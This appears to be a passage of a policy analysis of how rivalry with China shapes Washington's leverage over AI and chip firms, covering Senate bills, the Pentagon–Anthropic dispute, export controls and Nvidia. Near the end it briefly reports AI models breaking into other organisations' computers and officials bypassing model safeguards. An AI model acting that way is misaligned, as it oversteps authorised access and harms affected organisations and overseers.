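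Hawley described his bill modestly, telling Roll Call that the administration was already doing some of this testing informally and that he wanted to "put a little more process around it". He and Blumenthal were blunter in their letter to congressional leaders, writing, "Industry-led evaluations are not enough." As introduced in 2025, the bill would fine a developer at least $1 million a day for releasing an advanced model without taking part in the programme. It would therefore be much stricter than Trump's voluntary review, even if the tests were similar.

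Hawley went further at a Senate hearing on 30 September, promising a bill to make technology companies liable for attacks by their AI agents. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) noted that his call for new rules put him at odds with the White House and much of his party.

The bill from Thune and Klobuchar had more powerful backing, since Thune leads the Senate's Republican majority. It built on a measure that the two had got through committee in the previous Congress. *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) reported on 11 September a debate over whether to make companies responsible for designing safe AI products, with a role for federal courts. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft that would impose this duty of care, let the federal government block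 unsafe models, and override state AI laws. If this was the Thune–Klobuchar text, as seems likely, it went well beyond the testing and reporting that Basu described.

Ted Cruz, who had warned about Chinese AI in 2016 and led the fight for the moratorium on state laws in 2025, was negotiating with a Democrat over federal safety rules in the same bill. He may not have changed his mind about China, because the draft would have given him the preemption he had failed to get before. But his part in the talks shows that a firm believer in the AI race with China can support safety rules if they come with something he wants.

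The talks stalled anyway. At the end of September, Cruz said "we don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill" and that his committee could not vote on it until after the November election, a delay he said frustrated him (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Cantwell, who was not part of the negotiations, wanted strong federal standards and independent testing. In October, she published her own framework on catastrophic risks (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

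China explains only part of this failure. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, pointed to the short time left before the recess and to other priorities. Several senators told Roll Call that Republicans had not discussed AI regulation in depth at their policy lunch that week. Democrats agreed the matter was urgent but disagreed over whether to test models or shut down development. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump could veto whatever passed. Basu thought agreement on federal AI regulation was almost unimaginable that year and probably until early 2029, whichever party controlled Congress.

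The China argument matters most when someone who believes it can stop a bill alone. Trump can, and Johnson nearly can, because the Speaker largely controls which bills reach the House floor. Other Republicans have been less predictable. Mike Rogers, a Trump ally who was running for the Senate in Michigan, said that Amodei's September essay had convinced him that "we must slow down development" so that government could catch up. Tillis, the only senator who had voted to keep the moratorium, rejected Trump's claim that the danger was a hoax. He still wanted the industry to write the first rules, some of which Congress might later turn into law.

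Trump's public certainty did not end the debate among his staff. Senior officials had been meeting almost daily for months to plan possible guardrails, according to Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* describes one result, a draft order for a self-regulatory organisation covering the companies that make the most advanced models. American stockbrokers already have such a body, which writes rules for its members and can fine them. The draft circulated inside the administration for some weeks and then stalled. The companies instead signed the voluntary accord at the White House.

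Warner tried to pass his AI safety bill in the Senate around the end of September, but a Republican objection blocked it (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Two of his other bills passed, one on cybersecurity in health care and one on customer service at the tax agency.

None of the AI safety bills appears to have become law by early December. Any bill that has not passed both chambers when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Amodei proposed his legislation in November, too late for this Congress to do much with it.

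## How rivalry could raise or lower a government's bargaining power

An AI company that thinks officials will never punish it can resist an order, drag out negotiations or comply only on paper. Rivalry with China could make such defiance safer or riskier for the company. Political scientists have studied many of the reasons for this in other industries, especially banking.

### What business holds over government

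The American political scientist Charles Lindblom gave the classic account of what he called the privileged position of business in his 1977 book *Politics and Markets*. In a market economy, private companies decide where to invest and how many people to hire. Governments cannot order them to invest or hire, but voters blame governments when jobs disappear, so officials tend to protect investment before anyone lobbies them. Blokland's *Politics is no Match for Business* illustrates this with the dealings between Elon Musk and the German state of Brandenburg, where Tesla opened a factory.

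According to *The Structural Power of Business*, Lindblom saw politics as a negotiation that business does not always win, because governments control policy and have a legitimacy that companies lack. Later scholars asked why some companies do better in that negotiation than others. In *Structural power and political science in the post-crisis era*, Culpepper (2015) admits that older theories struggled to explain why business so often loses. He prefers to study the mutual dependence between companies and states, which lets some companies defy a government and some governments play companies off against each other.

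The 2008 financial crisis provided a good test. Culpepper and Reinke's *Structural Power and Bank Bailouts* compares how the American and British governments tried to make all their large banks accept state capital, including healthy ones that did not want it. American banks had much better access to their government, whose Treasury secretary, Hank Paulson, had run Goldman Sachs. Yet the healthy American banks gave in, while Britain's HSBC refused and threatened to sue.

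Culpepper and Reinke explain the difference by where the banks earned their money. HSBC made only about a fifth of its profits in Britain, so a hostile British regulator could do it limited harm. Its foreign business gave it what they call an outside option, something to fall back on if it refused the state's deal. Wells Fargo made 95% of its loans to American borrowers. When its chief executive objected, Paulson pointed to the regulators in the room and warned, "you're going to get a call tomorrow telling you you're undercapitalized". The comparison covers only a few banks in one extraordinary month, but it suggests that lobbying budgets don't reliably indicate whether an AI company could defy Washington.

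American officials already depend on AI investment in the way Lindblom described. Data & Society's *The Big AI State* (2026) notes that AI spending has begun to overshadow jobs and wages as a measure of the economy's health, and that Trump credits it with making the American economy the "HOTTEST" in the world. This dependence would make officials careful even if China had no AI industry. Rivalry also makes them fear for the country's position. According to *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025), governments outside the European Union have been wary of new AI laws because the laws might cost them a competitive advantage or drive innovation elsewhere. That fear can affect policy without any company making a threat.

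### A simple bargaining model

The following model is only an illustration. A company complies with a government's demand if:

**pS > C**

Here p is the chance that the state carries out its threat, S is what the company would then lose, including from fines, bans and withheld favours, and C is the cost of complying. HSBC could refuse because p and S were both low, whereas both were high for Wells Fargo.

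Rivalry with China can make officials less likely to carry out a threat against a leading AI company, because punishing it may help China. It can also give the company more to lose, because the company needs more from the state. If the cost of complying stays the same, the government gains leverage only when the second effect outweighs the first. If officials become half as likely to act, for example, the company must stand to lose more than twice as much as before. Rivalry can also raise the cost of complying if customers switch to a Chinese model while an American company complies.

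### Why a company might not believe the threat

**Punishing a leading company hurts the country's own position.** If one company holds most of a small American lead, crippling it could lose that lead, and the company's managers know this. The damage also spreads to the company's partners, and those with large investments have good reason to lobby for it. R Street Institute's *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and the AI Innovation Ecosystem* pointed out that action against Anthropic could hurt Amazon, which had invested about $8 billion in the company.

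**The state may depend on one supplier.** Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* compares the roughly $3.3 billion that Washington put into non-defence AI research in fiscal 2025 with more than $109 billion of private American investment in AI in 2024. The government therefore has no frontier model of its own. An army that has built one company's model into its planning can't replace it quickly, as the Pentagon found when it penalised Anthropic while using Claude in operations in Iran. *Infrastructural Capture*, from the Austrian foreign policy institute oiip, warns that American conduct may increasingly depend on the calculations of a few corporations. Rivalry probably deepens this dependence, because a government that fears falling behind will adopt AI before it has a second supplier ready.

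**The company may be a national champion**, which a government favours so that it can win abroad. *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) lists ways in which states strengthen such companies, including subsidies, priority access to chips and protection from antitrust law. *Becoming a State Project* (Theine and Bettin, 2026) argues that frontier AI companies seek the state's contracts and patronage, whereas the previous generation of technology companies tried to bypass the state. It also argues that states are starting to treat the survival and dominance of particular companies as their own goals. A government's threat to ruin such a company would be hard to believe.

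The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the big technology companies, disputes the reasoning behind national champions, arguing that promoting national monopolies does not necessarily make a country more competitive. Officials who agreed could punish a champion without thinking they were harming the country, so their threats to do so would be more credible.

**Companies can claim that any burden helps the rival.** *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how AI companies present themselves as essential to national security and ask for relief from regulation in return for voluntary cooperation. Facebook had prepared the same defence against a break-up. Officials often can't check such claims because they know much less than the companies do. Singh and Reuel note that OpenAI would not disclose the size, hardware or training methods of GPT-4. If a company says a test would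 delay it by three months, an official without technical staff has little basis for disagreeing. A better-staffed CAISI could therefore raise p.

The government may also hold back because, as The Cairo Review points out, the more leverage Washington takes over model releases, the more attractive Chinese open models become to customers abroad who worry about sudden interventions. This is a stronger reason to avoid erratic orders than to avoid clear rules, which customers can plan around.

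### Why a company might have more to lose

**Treating AI as a security issue lets officials use other laws.** An ordinary regulator usually has to propose a rule, collect comments and defend it in court, which can take years. Laws on trade, defence and government purchasing let officials act much faster if they find a threat to national security. Quartz (2026) reports that the two statutes the Pentagon used against Anthropic were written to protect federal systems from foreign adversaries. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that governments have always taken authority over technologies that changed the balance of state power, at least in their national security uses. It cites telecommunications, which private companies built before the state regulated them and required access. That precedent supports control over military and intelligence uses of AI, but has little bearing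 on civilian uses such as a chatbot for schools.

American courts often defer to the government on security. In January 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose the American market. In 1952, however, it ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, because Congress had not authorised it. A government's case is therefore strongest when a statute clearly supports it and the target is foreign. A domestic AI company has a better chance of winning. A judge in California largely blocked the action against Anthropic within weeks, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute Is a Test of Control* (2026). S falls when a company expects a court to suspend the penalty.

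Security framing can also discourage companies from fighting a rule. *Securitized political economy, investment regulation and business influence in a geoeconomic era* (Bauerle Danzman, 2025) examines a 2018 law that expanded government screening of foreign investment, mainly with China in mind. Many large companies disliked the law, but their registered lobbying on it came to about $582 million, compared with $3.3 billion on a Pacific trade agreement. Trade associations also did a larger share of the lobbying, which kept individual companies out of public view. Only four of the 27 witnesses at congressional hearings came from technology or finance. The bill's House sponsor, Robert Pittenger, said certain American companies had to decide whether they cared about America's national security or China's.

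The companies won one concession when Congress dropped a plan to screen American investment abroad. They accepted stronger export controls in exchange, and a 2023 executive order restricted some of that investment anyway. Bauerle Danzman presents the case as a first check of her theory rather than a full test. The case also differs from most AI safety rules because companies that opposed the investment law looked as if they were siding with China, whereas an AI company that opposes a safety rule can say it is defending America against China. Appeals to national security should therefore give Washington more leverage over Nvidia's sales to China than over the pace of research at OpenAI.

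The balance of bargaining power changes if officials come to see the model itself as the threat. The Takshashila Institution's *The Non-Proliferation Trap* (2026) argues that Anthropic helped bring this about by making the case that frontier AI is too dangerous to spread freely. The government then used the same reasoning to argue that a private company should not control the technology.

**Companies need things the state controls.** Singh and Reuel suggest that a government could restrict a company's access to chips or threaten to cut it off from a state-backed power grid. They cite a forecast that data centres worldwide will more than double their electricity use by 2030, to about 945 terawatt-hours a year. Companies also need help with local politics. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites a survey in which American opposition to local data centres rose 12 points in four months. Washington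 can attach conditions to its help with permits, land and protection from foreign copying.

Frontier AI companies are also financially fragile. According to *Sovereign by necessity?*, their borrowing far exceeds their earnings, so they depend on investors' confidence. A government threat could raise their borrowing costs before any official acts on it. In 2008, the weakest banks had to accept whatever terms the government offered, and an AI company in need of a rescue might have to do the same. But its failure could also damage an economy that relies on AI spending, which would make officials less willing to cause it.

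**Moving to the rival's territory is unrealistic for most AI companies.** An American AI company that moved to China would lose legal access to the best American chips, most of its customers and probably many of its staff. It would also face a government that controls companies more tightly. Moving to a friendly country is more realistic. Singh and Reuel think the threat of relocation could deter regulators in a country such as Singapore, where technology provided 17.7% of GDP in 2024.

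An AI company would find it harder to escape the US government's reach by moving abroad. The economists Maggiori and Schreger explain that the US government can try to stop the Dutch company ASML from selling advanced chipmaking machines to China by pressing either the company or the Dutch government. It could use both routes against an AI company that moved to the Netherlands. The company would still need American-designed chips and American customers, so its outside option would be much weaker than HSBC's.

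Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, explain why so much of this power lies in America. Global networks tend to concentrate around a few hubs, such as SWIFT, the messaging system through which banks arrange payments. A state with legal authority over a hub can use it to watch others (the "panopticon effect") or cut them off (the "chokepoint effect"), but only if it has suitable laws and institutions at home. America and its allies could do both in finance, but on the internet America could collect information and had no domestic institutions for ordering other countries to be cut off.

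Farrell and Newman mainly study how one state coerces another, which usually requires the companies that run the hubs to obey. A government that wants to use American AI against China therefore has a strong motive to gain control over AI companies first. AI models are less of a chokepoint than SWIFT, though, because customers can download a Chinese alternative. Chips and cloud computing fit Farrell and Newman's pattern better. A Cairo Review article predicts that cloud providers will become "quasi-regulators" of frontier AI, which would let officials pressure an AI company through its cloud provider.

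**A government can replace a company more easily when it has domestic competitors.** If OpenAI, Google and xAI can do most of what Anthropic does, the government can switch suppliers and the country keeps most of its lead. This raises p. Competition also raises S, because the punished company's customers can leave for its American competitors and may not return. The government would lose this leverage if the companies merged into a single national project.

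But the government's ability to replace a company helps it only against one company at a time. If all the leading companies resist the same rule, officials have no American substitute, and punishing them all would endanger America's lead in AI. This ability also helps little when one model is much better than the rest at something the government needs, such as finding software vulnerabilities.

### Two cases with opposite outcomes

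Suppose the government asks a company to hold back a new model for three months of testing, which would cost the company $2 billion. The table shows three situations, with invented numbers. The first has no foreign rival, while the other two have one but differ in the company's position at home.

| | No foreign rival | Rivalry, and one indispensable company | Rivalry, and several companies that depend on the state |
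|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the state acts (p) | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| Company's loss if it does (S) | $6 billion | $10 billion | $20 billion |
| Expected loss from refusing (pS) | $3 billion | $1 billion | $8 billion |
| Cost of complying (C) | $2 billion | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| What the company does | Complies | Refuses | Complies |

If rivalry with China made a company indispensable, the company would openly refuse government demands and warn that the delay from complying would help China. Officials would extend deadlines, grant exemptions or weaken the demands, and investors would hardly react to officials' threats. The government might then settle for an agreement that required little more than the company already did. Everyone could still call it a success, so a signed agreement alone is weak evidence that the government had bargaining power.

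A company that was easy to replace and needed the state's help would give in quietly, perhaps before officials issued a formal order. It would lobby over technical details, preferably through a trade association, and might praise the policy in public. Even a rumour of a penalty would worry its lenders.

Officials would rarely punish anyone in either case, because punishing the indispensable company would hurt the government too much and the dependent one has already complied. The absence of penalties is therefore weak evidence of which side has more bargaining power. Better evidence is what the company gave up, and whether it had planned to do so anyway. When officials carry out a serious threat, someone has probably miscalculated, or the company cares about something besides money. Its founders may think a demand is wrong, or its best researchers may threaten to leave if it complies. Either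 would make C much higher than the company's accounts suggest.

A smaller penalty can give a government more leverage than a larger one if the government is more likely to impose it. In the case of the indispensable company, a 10% chance of losing $10 billion, an expected loss of $1 billion, was not enough to make the company comply. If officials instead threatened a $4 billion fine and had a 60% chance of imposing it, the expected loss would be $2.4 billion and the company would comply. A government that worries about harming its own industry can therefore gain leverage by having smaller penalties available, such as daily fines or slower permits, because it may never be willing to impose a ban that could destroy the company.

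Companies also learn from how the state treats their competitors. In 2008, Barclays was financially weaker than HSBC and depended much more on Britain. Culpepper and Reinke think Barclays would have had to accept state capital if HSBC had not refused it first. An AI company that sees a competitor defy Washington without penalty will think Washington is less likely to follow through on its threats. This gives officials some reason to carry out a threat even when doing so hurts the country in the short run.

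## What happened when Washington pressed its AI companies

In March 2026 the Pentagon carried out a serious threat against Anthropic, but the company still refused the Pentagon's terms. In June Anthropic switched off its two newest models almost as soon as the Commerce Department told it to block foreign users. Nvidia bargained directly with the president over its sales to China and for a long time got most of what it wanted. Officials and companies cited foreign rivals in most of these disputes, but the outcomes depended more on which laws officials could use and what the company stood to lose by complying.

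### The two uses Anthropic refused

At the start of 2026, Claude was the only frontier model available on the military's classified systems. The military used it that January in the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment*. Anthropic had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million and had loosened its usual terms for national security work. But it still prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that fire with no human involvement.

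In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to add "any lawful use" language to its AI contracts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a later court opinion. Pentagon officials made the same demand of OpenAI, Google and xAI, and said Anthropic's usage limits left too many grey areas to be workable.

The two sides disagreed partly because the law permits so much surveillance. Axios explained that the Pentagon can already collect large amounts of information about Americans, from social media posts to concealed-carry permits. In the past nobody had enough staff to read it all, but a model could combine such records into a profile of almost anyone, possibly without breaking any law. A promise to use Claude only lawfully would therefore not have met Anthropic's objection. Amodei also said that current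 models were not reliable enough to fire weapons without a human in control.

The Pentagon's best argument for deciding how the military uses Anthropic's AI was that voters can remove a president who misuses the armed forces but have no say over Anthropic's terms of service. But companies routinely refuse to sell the government particular products, and an official who dislikes a supplier's terms can normally buy from someone else.

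### The ultimatum

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and gave Anthropic three days to accept the new terms. He threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without its restrictions, or to designate the company a supply-chain risk. Amodei refused on 26 February, saying the threats contradicted each other because one treated Claude as essential to national security and the other as a danger.

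Hegseth never used the Defense Production Act. Lawyers disagreed over whether it could force a company to sell a product on terms it had never offered, and Anthropic would certainly have sued. The designation was easier to impose, but it deprived the Pentagon of a product that its own officials praised. One of them had told Axios that removing Claude would be painful and that the Pentagon would make Anthropic "pay a price for forcing our hand like this".

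On 27 February Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth made his formal determination on 3 March, and three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Claude within 180 days. That period ended on 2 September, but the Pentagon was apparently still removing Claude late that month.

The Pentagon could act partly because it had another supplier. OpenAI announced an agreement for classified work within hours of the deadline. It accepted the "all lawful purposes" wording but maintained that the contract and existing law still ruled out mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A few days later, after criticism from users and some of its staff, it added more explicit language on surveillance. The switch did have a drawback, as a senior official had admitted to Axios that competing models were "just behind" for specialised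 government work.

Losing the contract threatened Anthropic far less than losing business from its other customers. Even if the Pentagon had paid the full $200 million in a single year, that would have been about 1.4% of the company's $14 billion annual revenue. Axios expected the designation to make every company that did business with the Pentagon certify that it did not use Claude in its own work, and eight of the ten biggest American companies used Claude. In court papers in March, Anthropic's finance chief said the government's actions could reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars.

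The penalty turned out to be narrower, barring the use of Claude only for Defense Department work, according to the Associated Press report by Huamani (2026), *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. A company that builds aircraft for the air force cannot use Claude on that project but can still use it to write its advertising.

### Did punishing Anthropic help China?

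Both sides cited China during the dispute. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told CBS News that the military had to prepare for what China was doing and could not sign away its ability to respond. Amodei wanted to show that a company could refuse the Pentagon and still be on America's side, so he wrote in his statement refusing Hegseth's terms that Anthropic had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party and had supported strong chip controls.

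Other people in the industry went further and argued that punishing a leading American AI company would harm the country's competitiveness. In March, more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, made this argument in a brief supporting Anthropic. They had little commercial reason to help Anthropic, since their employers stood to win its customers, but they also shared its worries about surveillance and autonomous weapons.

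So far there is little sign that the designation reduced the American lead. Basu noted in September that Anthropic had released stronger models throughout the year and that its leaked prospectus for a stock market listing laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. The damage might have been greater if a court hadn't blocked the broader measures so early.

The clearest harm was to the government itself. In June, Nextgov reported that parts of the National Security Agency had lost access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 amid the dispute. Three weeks earlier, Trump's order on frontier models had put the agency's director in charge of deciding which models have dangerous cyber abilities. The government presumably wants the agency to have the best model for finding software vulnerabilities so that it can stay ahead of Chinese hackers.

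### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth relied on two procurement laws, and Anthropic had to challenge his use of each in a separate court. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended most of the government's measures in March. In August she ruled that the designation before her was "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley (2026) reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. She found that the Pentagon had punished the company for criticising the department's views on AI.

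The other case concerned a 2018 law on the security of government supply chains. Challenges under that law go straight to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing tasks the Pentagon considered authorised and necessary, Huamani reported.

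The fear has some basis, because a company can train the next version of its model to refuse uses it disapproves of, and the customer may not notice until it needs the model. But most software suppliers can also change their products through updates. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over all contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive. It also said that Hegseth had not provided the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

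On 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full D.C. Circuit would probably agree to a rehearing, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed panels that sided with the executive. For now, the Pentagon can exclude Claude under one of the two laws it has used, although a judge has found its use of the other illegal.

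If the D.C. Circuit's ruling stands, the government will have more leverage over every AI company with a defence business. Officials could punish a supplier for refusing contract terms without having to show that it had done anything disloyal, and companies would know this before they began negotiating.

Anthropic had not accepted the terms by early December. It kept both prohibitions and lost the military as a customer. The Pentagon got suppliers that were more compliant but lost the model it had wanted to keep.

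### The government switches off two models

Washington restricted foreign access to American frontier models in June 2026. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. By 12 June it had received an export-control directive to suspend access for foreign nationals, and it disabled both models for all customers, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. American users lost access too, although the directive did not cover them.

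The explanation probably lies in how the law defines an export. Giving controlled technology to a foreign national counts as an export even if that person is in the United States. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, advised AI companies to consider whether they needed to check their users' nationality. Few software companies collect that information, so Anthropic could not have excluded only foreign nationals immediately.

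Officials acted after reportedly finding ways to bypass the models' safeguards (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*). A senior administration official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in addressing the vulnerabilities, which he said had damaged the government's trust (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). The Pentagon was fighting Anthropic in court at the time, so it is hard to know how much of the government's response reflected a judgement about Fable 5 and how much reflected hostility to Anthropic.

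The government relaxed the controls in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic release Mythos to some American companies (Albergotti and Smith, 2026, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). OpenAI gave a new model a limited release the same day. On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on both Anthropic models after reviewing the security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026, *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*) expected Anthropic to reactivate each model for its users.

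The controls lasted 18 days, less than the 30-day review in the order Trump had signed on 2 June, but that review was voluntary. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used a different law to impose something close to a compulsory licence. An AI company that read only the June order would have badly underestimated the government's power over it.

Anthropic could fight the Pentagon for months, but it had good reasons to obey the Commerce Department immediately. Each wilful violation of export law can bring up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. Congress also exempted most export-control decisions from the usual procedures for challenging an agency in court. The Commerce Department had ordered Anthropic to temporarily stop selling a product, whereas the Pentagon wanted it to take part in something it thought was wrong.

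The directive covered people from allied countries as well as from China, so it was poorly suited to the rivalry with China. It may even have helped Chinese developers such as Z.ai, which used the cut-off to promote its own model within days.

### Nvidia buys permission to sell

Nvidia's dispute with Washington has been about selling chips to China. In April 2025 the administration told the company that it would need a licence to sell China the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier export limits. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied Trump in person, and by July the administration had promised to grant the licences.

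In August Nvidia and its smaller competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from these sales in China. Trump said he had asked for 20% and Huang had bargained him down. The arrangement was legally doubtful, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the 2018 export-control law forbids fees for licence applications. Nvidia had the clearest grounds to sue, but it wanted the licences.

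Supporters and opponents of the sales both cited China. Huang argued that American chips should remain the standard everywhere, and that if Nvidia left China, its customers there would fund Huawei's development instead. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack". Critics replied that the chips would reduce China's most serious disadvantage in AI. In November 2025, Huang also told the Financial Times that China was going to win the AI race, partly because of its looser regulation and cheaper energy, but he softened the remark within hours.

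The deal brought in hardly any money. The Financial Times reported that Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying the H20, partly because Lutnick's comment had offended senior officials. Nvidia's H20 sales were only about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October 2025, and 15% of that would be $7.5 million. Beijing also had leverage over Nvidia, and used it to undo a deal that both Washington and the company had wanted.

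In December 2025 Trump approved sales of the much more powerful H200 to China in return for a 25% cut. The following month, the Commerce Department issued rules requiring it to review each sale individually. Exports to China cannot exceed half of what the seller supplies to American customers, and a laboratory in the United States must test the chips first. Because the chips come from Taiwan, they enter the country for testing, and the government collects its 25% as an import tariff, which gets around the ban on export taxes.

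The 25% levy took part of Nvidia's revenue from sales that would otherwise have been illegal, so it is weak evidence of the government's power over the company. In exchange, the government gave up a restriction that, by Scott Alexander's figures, matters far more to the American lead than any domestic safety rule. Officials also gained a financial reason to approve more sales. Huang got more from the exchange than Washington did, though Chinese customers' access still depended on both the American and Chinese governments.

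### The chip bills

Congress tried to take some of these decisions away from the president. In 2025 the Senate added the GAIN AI Act to its version of the annual defence bill. The act would have given American buyers first refusal on advanced chips. Nvidia led a lobbying campaign against it with the White House's support, and negotiators removed the act from the bill, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

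The bill divided the industry because it would have favoured American AI companies over Chinese ones. Cloud providers short of chips had reason to like it, and some of Nvidia's biggest customers liked it. Nvidia answered that it already had enough chips for American buyers and that the bill would only restrict competition abroad.

Members of Congress then tried again with three other measures.

| Bill | What it would do | Position on 9 December 2026 |
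|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act | Give American buyers first refusal on advanced AI chips | Negotiators removed it from the defence bill in 2025 |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Block sales of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months | In the House's final version of the defence bill |
| Chip Security Act | Require exported AI chips to have a way of verifying their location | In the House's final version of the defence bill |
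| Match Act | Tighten limits on selling China the machines that make advanced chips, including those of the Dutch company ASML | In the House's final version of the defence bill |

The AI OVERWATCH Act would leave a large gap because it would stop Trump from approving Blackwell chips for China without reversing his approval of the H200. The H200 is one generation behind Blackwell, and Washington still allows it into China case by case (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).

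The Chip Security Act also gave China a chance to press Nvidia. In July 2025 China's internet regulator, citing American lawmakers' calls to track chips, summoned the company to explain whether its H20 chips contained back doors. Nvidia said they did not, and warned against building remote "kill switches" into chips. A tracking requirement would help Washington find smuggled chips, but it could also lead Chinese customers who buy legally to choose Huawei instead.

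When the three measures moved towards the defence bill in July 2026, Beijing called them a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Nvidia and AMD lobbied the White House to remove or soften the measures, according to Mills (2026, *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*). Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, warned that the companies' profits might override national security. As of late September, Nvidia might still win, as it had the year before.

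### Jensen Huang's November

Nvidia's position changed in November, when Huang resigned after reports about his personal conduct, including a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia products. American officials allege that she is a Chinese spy, which Huang disputes. Federal prosecutors have been looking into whether Megaspeed helped smuggle Nvidia's products to China, and the company denies wrongdoing.

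On 10 November, Reuters expected the allegations to help the three chip measures (*Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access*, 2026). Six days later, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to close a loophole in its chip controls. Dille called the rule the first policy response to the scandal (*Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, 2026).

Nvidia's board brought Huang back on 23 November, less than two weeks after his resignation, and Trump claimed credit. NPR reported that the board, citing information from the government, said Huang's return posed no national security risk. Boards don't normally consult the president's officials when choosing a chief executive, but Nvidia's needed their reassurance because the company sells a product the government treats as a strategic asset, and because suspicion of Chinese influence could have led it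 to lose licences and contracts.

That is leverage, even if nobody gave Nvidia an order, because an administration that can help a chief executive return can also make it difficult for one to stay. There is no evidence that Trump asked for anything in exchange, and he had long been friendly with Huang. But it would be awkward for Nvidia to oppose him publicly in its next dispute.

A week later Nvidia expanded its export-control and national security programmes (Dille, 2026, *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs*). Huang was due to testify before the Senate within days, so the timing was probably deliberate. At the hearing on 3 December, he testified that he now believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips. In 2025 the company had said there was no evidence that chips were being diverted.

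Shortly before he led that hearing, Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to include the three bills. The Business Times reported that by 9 December Congress was on course to pass them within days, and credited the bipartisan criticism of Huang with persuading lawmakers.

The scandal was not the only reason, since lawmakers had prepared the bills for months and had put the AI OVERWATCH Act into the defence bill in July. But the scandal deprived Nvidia of its most useful argument, that selling chips kept China dependent on America. As long as Huang could say this, senators could see Nvidia as a national champion. The company became much harder to defend once the hearings were about smuggling and an alleged spy. American businesses that opposed tighter investment screening in 2018 had faced a similar problem.

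### The White House accord

Trump's safety agreement with the companies involved much less pressure. On 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

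The accord says that companies training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons. They should also stop models from hacking or entering computer systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems it finds.
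3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. A committee of independent directors oversees the work and receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. The accord raises the possibility of making the measures law later, but it creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies should police themselves.

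The whole accord is voluntary. Each company chooses its own auditor, who reports to the company's board. Banks manage risk similarly, but government examiners can also read a bank's reports and punish it for ignoring them. Without examiners, much depends on how managers respond to bad news. Basu noted that, on the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models started breaking into other organisations' computers.

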